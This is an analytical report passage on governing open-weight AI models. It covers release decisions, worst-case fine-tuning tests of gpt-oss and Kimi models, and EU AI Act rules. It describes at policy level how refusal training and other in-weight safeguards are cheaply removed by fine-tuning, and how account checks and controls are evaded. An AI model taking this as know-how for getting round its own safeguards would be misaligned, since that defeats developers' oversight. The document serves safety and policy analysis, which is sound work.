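Licence terms, like those BigScience attached to BLOOM, also depend on the user's cooperation. A company with lawyers and a reputation will usually read and follow the terms. An anonymous user has little reason to, and Denuvo's search for the cracker voices38 shows how hard it can be to sue an unidentified person. According to the *Framework*, people who upload altered versions of a model to hosting sites don't reliably keep the original restrictions, so the next user may never see them.

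Both measures can still prevent some misuse by ordinary businesses, which don't want legal trouble, but they do very little to stop people who would use a model to kill.

### The case for governing more than the model

Goemans and colleagues also argue for checks outside the model, but they worry less about people removing safeguards than about abilities that no developer can see before release.

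Most current AI rules focus on the model. The developer tests what it can do, then adds safeguards in proportion. This works only if the tests find the abilities that matter. Goemans and colleagues argue that a growing share of ability comes from what people do with a model afterwards, and they divide these gains into three kinds.

| Gain | Where it comes from | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | Letting the model compute for longer on each problem | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens |
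| Systems gain | Tools and software built around the model | Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw |
| Asset gain | Data or equipment that the developer doesn't have | A government combines a model with its own secret research on pathogens |

These improvements cost far less than training a new model, and once someone publishes a good way to build software around a model, others can copy it freely. When a new method appears, any developer can test its model again, but it can tighten the model's safeguards only if it hasn't published the weights.

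Goemans and colleagues therefore want to add four kinds of governance to model testing. System governance would make a company responsible for testing any much more capable product it builds from somebody else's model. Entity governance would set rules for organisations, such as requiring internal reporting channels, safety committees and perhaps a licence to operate. Agent governance would, for example, give each AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) an identity and limit what it can access. Cloud governance would use the checks described above.

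They see societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as a complement to all four, and give DNA screening as an example. Resilience doesn't require finding the person misusing a model or knowing which model they used.

This plan is hard to apply to open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues concede that entity governance works poorly for them, because responsibility is spread over many people, some of whom belong to no organisation. System governance covers companies that sell products, but not people who build tools for private use. Agent identities are more promising if the services that agents deal with require them. If a bank turned away unidentified agents, for example, someone who retrained a model couldn't disable the check, because the bank would be running it.

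One objection is that controlling the leading models might be enough, because the base model still determines most of what a system can do. Big Sleep and other impressive systems used leading models. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do harm as widely available models improve, even if only the leading models have the most dangerous abilities. Their reply is supported by how closely open-weight models follow the leading ones. A system that needs a leading model today may work with a downloaded one within a year.

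Another objection is that the proposals from Goemans and colleagues are premature or unworkable. They accept that some of the obstacles may be insurmountable, but answer that it would be riskier to wait until model testing had clearly failed. This is a good reason to study the proposals, but it isn't evidence that any of them would work. They also don't measure how much of recent progress came from outside the model, though they call for that research. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved from model developers to the companies that use their models. But Google is also a large cloud provider and would have to run some of the proposed checks.

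### The measures side by side

In the table, a measure survives download if it can still hinder someone who has their own copy of a model. It survives fine-tuning if retraining the model doesn't remove it, and it can be repaired if whoever runs it can improve it after the model's release. The last column rates the strength of the evidence for each row's entries, so "strong" can mean strong evidence that a measure fails.

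| Measure | Where it sits | Survives download? | Survives fine-tuning? | Can be repaired? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes | No | Only in new versions | Strong |
| Training for tamper resistance | In the weights | Yes | Briefly | Only in new versions | Strong for models of up to 8 billion weights |
| Unlearning | In the weights | Yes | Rarely | Only in new versions | Strong |
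| Data filtering | In the weights | Yes | Partly, by slowing relearning | Only in new versions | Moderate, from small models and with disputed measurements |
| System prompts, filters and monitoring | On the developer's server | No, since users can leave them out | Yes, while the developer hosts the model | Yes | Moderate, much of it from developers |
| Account checks and selected access | On the developer's server | No | Yes, while the developer hosts the model | Yes | Moderate, with known large-scale evasion |
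| Security for private weights | On the developer's computers | No | No, once someone has the weights | Only before a theft | Weak, because thefts may stay secret |
| Export controls on AI chips | At borders and suppliers | Yes, for large models | Yes | Yes | Moderate that they hinder, weak on how much |
| DNA synthesis screening | At suppliers and in benchtop machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong that voluntary screening had gaps, none yet on the new US rules |
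| Repairing software flaws | In the software under attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong where people install repairs, weak on Glasswing's overall effect |
| Cloud provider checks | At companies that rent out computers | Yes, except for models run elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Weak, mostly proposals |
| Hosting-site takedowns | On download sites | Only for people without a copy yet | Yes, if the site checks altered versions | Yes, for future downloads | Weak, from a few cases |
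| Location and usage checks in chips | In the user's hardware | Yes, on chips that have them | Yes | Partly | Weak, mostly proposals and comparisons with other locks |
| Watermarks | In the weights or the software that runs them | Partly | Often not | Only in new versions | Moderate that users can remove them |
| Licence terms | In law | Yes, for users who obey them | Yes in law, but often lost in altered copies | Only for new versions | Moderate that they get lost, weak on how many users obey |
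| Agent identities | At services that deal with agents | Yes, if services insist on them | Yes | Yes | Weak, mostly proposals |

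## How should release decisions and laws take this into account?

DNA screening, software repairs and other checks outside a model take years to put in place, but a developer can publish a model's weights in a day. It can never take them back, so it has to judge the danger before release. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the model's refusals, so the developer should judge what the model can do without those refusals and after some further training by a capable attacker.

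### Testing the worst case

OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

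The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. The altered model complied with almost every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. They then trained it for biology by having it practise using a web browser and finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. They trained it for hacking on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means a model could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

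On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 once, by one point, and lost three times. On further tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the best open-weight model at biology, but on most tests an existing open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

The extra training hardly made gpt-oss better at hacking. It still scored below o3 on the competition puzzles, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The trained gpt-oss mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

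Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models without giving those models the same extra training, so the rivals could probably have done more harm than their scores suggest. But the researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they had fairly little training data, used simple software around the model, and didn't try teaching it the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. OpenAI was also judging its own product.

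All these models are now far behind the leading ones, so the finding is mainly of historical interest. The method has become more important, because larger models tend to have a wider gap between what they will do with their safeguards and what they can do without them, according to research cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

A worst-case test can use only the methods that exist at the time. If a developer releases a model that scores five points below the developer's limit on a dangerous task, and better software later adds ten points, the model will exceed the limit even though its weights haven't changed. Developers therefore need to leave a margin, but nobody knows how large it should be.

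### What developers tested in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard for such a model. The company therefore fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller related model to comply with harmful requests, and tested them on weapons and hacking. It found that they were no more useful for these purposes than open-weight models already available. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. The post gives no scores, so readers can't tell how close the altered models came to being dangerous.

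The British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that month, before the company published the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so these scores may be fairly close to what it can do without refusals, although the testers didn't train it further.

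Moonshot went beyond testing with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It found that the model was getting better at hacking during training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that Moonshot also published a comparison with a version trained without these cuts, which developers rarely do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from the test, in which each model had to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software.

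| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts had a small effect, removing less than 10 of the roughly 57 points the new model would otherwise have gained over K3.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that the public has had for at least three months. The cuts put it below DeepSeek's open-weight model on this test instead of above it. But someone with the weights could try to train the missing skill back in, and the 90.5% is a rough guide to how far they might get. If they succeeded, they would have the best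 open-weight model on the test. Maier's account doesn't mention Moonshot trying to find out how much this retraining would cost.

Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing it. It might also have learned a good deal from trying to undo the model's safeguards itself. Anthropic ran this experiment after the release, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. Any developer that can train a leading model can afford to do the same, and it is better to do it before releasing the weights.

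### How much does a release add?

Thinking Machines and OpenAI both justified their releases mainly by marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

It makes sense to ask what releasing a model would add to what people can already get. If attackers can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, withholding another one protects hardly anyone and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Asking this question also keeps people from blaming a model for giving out information that any library has.

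The usual objection is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of some dangerous skill, and every developer releases only models that score at most three points higher than the best one already available. After ten releases the score could be 80, even though no single release looked dangerous. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

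Judging releases by marginal risk also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Once one company publishes a model with a dangerous ability, every other company can truthfully say that its equally dangerous model adds little risk.

The result also depends heavily on which models are compared. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models, but an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past account checks and filters, and the developer can cut them off. An open-weight model that is slightly less capable than a closed one can therefore add a lot of risk. Comparing an open-weight model with other open-weight models, as Thinking Machines did, avoids this problem. Two models with the same score can still differ in how much they cost to run and how easy they are to adapt, and Thinking Machines says it considered such differences.

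The *Framework*, which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, recommends the most testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed leaders and only light checks for those well below them. Light checks could become inadequate as the leaders improve, because if the best closed models can help a novice make a biological weapon, a model well below them may also be able to. The *Framework* partly addresses this by setting absolute red lines for each kind of danger and asking developers to review periodically whether many small increases have changed what is safe to release.

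An absolute limit, by contrast, does little good after somebody else has crossed it. A developer needs the absolute limit to judge when a model is dangerous, and the marginal comparison to judge how much harm it can still prevent by holding the model back.

### The case for withholding dangerous models

Some people propose that developers keep a model's weights private when its worst-case abilities pass some danger threshold, though few want to keep every model closed. The main argument for this proposal is that developers can release the weights later but can't recall them after release.

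Waiting also has a cost. Suppose that m months of further testing have a chance q of revealing a danger serious enough to stop the release, that the release would have added harm H, and that each month of delay loses benefits worth B. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × H > m × B

If H is $10 billion and B is $10 million, a three-month wait is worth it as long as q is above 0.3%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but the example shows why the size of the possible harm matters. For a model that might help start a pandemic, even a very small q justifies a long wait.

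The strongest reply is that H may be small, because a rival will soon release something similar. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by a few months to most of a year. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) give an early example in *Beyond the Binary*. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outscored it on general tests. They acknowledge that those tests don't measure the risk Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But one company's restraint can't hold an ability back for long if its competitors have no threshold.

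This reply works better for some developers than for others. The company with the best open-weight model has the most to add by releasing a better one, and if that release is a mistake, no other developer's release makes up for it. A delay of a few months can also give people enough time to repair important software. A threshold that governments imposed on all the leading developers would be much harder to undercut, but those governments would have to include China's, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from there.

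### The case for releasing with conditions

Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay freely available. For riskier models, researchers could apply for approval to download the weights, as they now do for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could use the model in a controlled environment without holding a copy. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds so that companies didn't each set their own.

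The *Framework* sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a model in the green zone if the risk would be acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, and in the red zone, it should suspend the release. The ability thresholds for the yellow and red zones should be lower if the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them afterwards.

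Thinking Machines suggests a similar progression, from access for a few users to monitored public access and possibly to open weights. Before that last step, a company can let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. Customers get much of the freedom of open weights, and the company can still watch for misuse and revoke access. Thinking Machines sells this kind of service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend it, but the reasoning is sound.

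Approved downloads look like the weakest of these stages. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023, and the weights leaked in about a week. Keeping the weights on a server avoids that problem but prevents some research that requires full access to the model. That loss matters because studying open weights taught researchers much of what they know about how easily refusals can be removed.

A staged release also helps only if people use the time and the developer is prepared to stop. Two weeks gave Z.ai's partners time to try GLM-5.3, but was far too short for hospitals to install fixes for any flaws the partners found. Thinking Machines says it hasn't yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should pause it. Until developers commit to such rules in advance, a company under commercial pressure can move a model through the stages on schedule, regardless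 of the evidence.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of open release, which would leave most of the world without them. For those models, they agree with people who favor withholding weights. The two camps mostly disagree about how dangerous a model must be before its weights are withheld, and who should set that threshold.

### The case for keeping access open

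Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, worries about who would be left without access. He cites a count of the regions where cloud companies offer AI chips, with 49 in the United States and China and 52 in all other countries combined. A country without such chips can't train its own leading model. It can download one and adapt it to its own language and laws, or it can depend on a foreign company that may raise prices, change the model or withdraw it. Anthropic's shutdown in June, on orders from Washington, suggests this worry is reasonable.

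He also argues that restrictions push people towards tools that nobody oversees. His evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is weak support, since withheld model weights are not the reason staff paste company documents into a public chatbot. The smuggling is better evidence that determined buyers get around controls, but it doesn't show how many others gave up.

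His third argument is that closed models are vulnerable too, since researchers cheaply removed GPT-3.5's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. That experiment is a good reason for companies to supervise such services, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is as safe, because nobody can supervise what people do with a downloaded copy.

Gomes would combine openness with controls built into AI chips and overseen by an international body, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material. Chips would keep a signed record of every large training run, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in regularly. This proposal is hard to reconcile with his own account of the problem. He stresses that removing refusals takes negligible computing, so a record of large training runs would miss it. Tying a model to approved machines would also remove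 much of the independence he values in open weights. And the same few countries and companies that dominate AI now would build the chips.

The concern about power remains strong, and safety tests can't settle it. Even if a government could measure a model's danger perfectly, it would still have to decide how much risk to accept to avoid depending on a handful of foreign companies. The concern matters much less for most models, since all three camps would publish those that are harmless with their safeguards removed. For the dangerous ones, Gomes himself describes a compromise in which governments pay for monitored access to powerful models in countries that can't afford their own. That would spread the benefits more widely than a closed model does now, though the host could still withdraw access.

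### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that deal directly with open models. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to document how they built the model, give information to businesses that use it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open licence.

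This exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less. Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers, whether or not the weights are open. Because developers can't easily monitor a model after publishing it, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on clear documentation.

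The amount of training is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before the model is finished, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous the model is. Small models keep improving, and Gomes notes that many models people run on their own computers fall below the threshold.

The rules for people who modify a model have a bigger gap. Someone who significantly changes a model becomes the provider of a new one and takes on a provider's duties for the change. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a change is significant if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

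Removing refusals takes nowhere near that much. Suppose that GLM-5.3 took 10²⁵ calculations to train, so that the threshold for modifying it is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Anthropic used about 2,200 processor-hours to remove its refusals. Even if every processor ran at a full 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total would have been

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹

or about one four-hundredth of the threshold. Adding dangerous knowledge can be cheap as well. When researchers taught the filtered Deep Ignorance models the biology they had missed, they used 305 million tokens, against 550 billion in the original training. That is about 0.06% of the original, and the threshold is roughly 600 times higher.

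The Commission set a high threshold because huge numbers of businesses, hospitals and hobbyists fine-tune models, and a low one would turn people who only wanted a chatbot to understand Portuguese contracts into regulated providers. The one-third figure is only a guideline. According to the *Framework*, the underlying test is whether a change significantly alters a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that stripping the safeguards from a very capable model alters its systemic risk, however little computing it took.

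A rule based on the effect of a change to a model would fit the danger better. It would have to be drafted carefully, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Lawmakers could limit the duty to people who publish altered weights of models that already pose systemic risk, which would exempt a hospital that adapts a model for its own use. The rule would still be difficult to enforce against anonymous uploaders, so in practice it would mostly affect companies and the sites that host the files.

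### Laws aimed at what people do

A legislature can also ban a harmful use regardless of how anyone built or changed the model. An amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026 bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

The ban on nudification apps applies regardless of how much computing a model used or whether its weights are open, so a seller can't avoid it by showing that they used little computing to modify somebody else's model. Sellers also need customers, advertising and a way to take payment, which makes them easier to find than someone who fine-tunes a model at home. The ban doesn't cover image generators that people use for other things.

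It will do much less about a person who runs an altered image model on their own computer and shows nobody the result. If they later share the pictures, the police may identify that person through the victim, but by then the harm has happened.

Gomes points out that the EU's revised product liability rules can make a company pay for damage caused by a modified model it deploys. This gives businesses a reason to test the models they download, but it has little effect on anonymous private users. The *Framework* adds that responsibility is still unsettled when one person publishes a model, another removes its cap and a third misuses it.

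China is considering a rule that falls between a limit on models and a ban on uses. Draft export controls from October 2026 would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The controls would apply based on what a product can do, regardless of its size. If publishing weights counted as an export, they might greatly affect Chinese open-weight developers, since a good general programming model can do much of what these products do.

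Banning specific uses of a model suits harms that are frequent, visible and limited in size, such as fake nudes and fraud. Victims complain, investigators learn the pattern, and punishing some offenders discourages others. Such bans are a poor defence against a biological attack. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime almost everywhere, and someone willing to kill thousands of people is unlikely to be deterred by an extra penalty for using AI. Governments therefore have to act before the weights are public, or stop the attacker at a point such as the DNA supplier.
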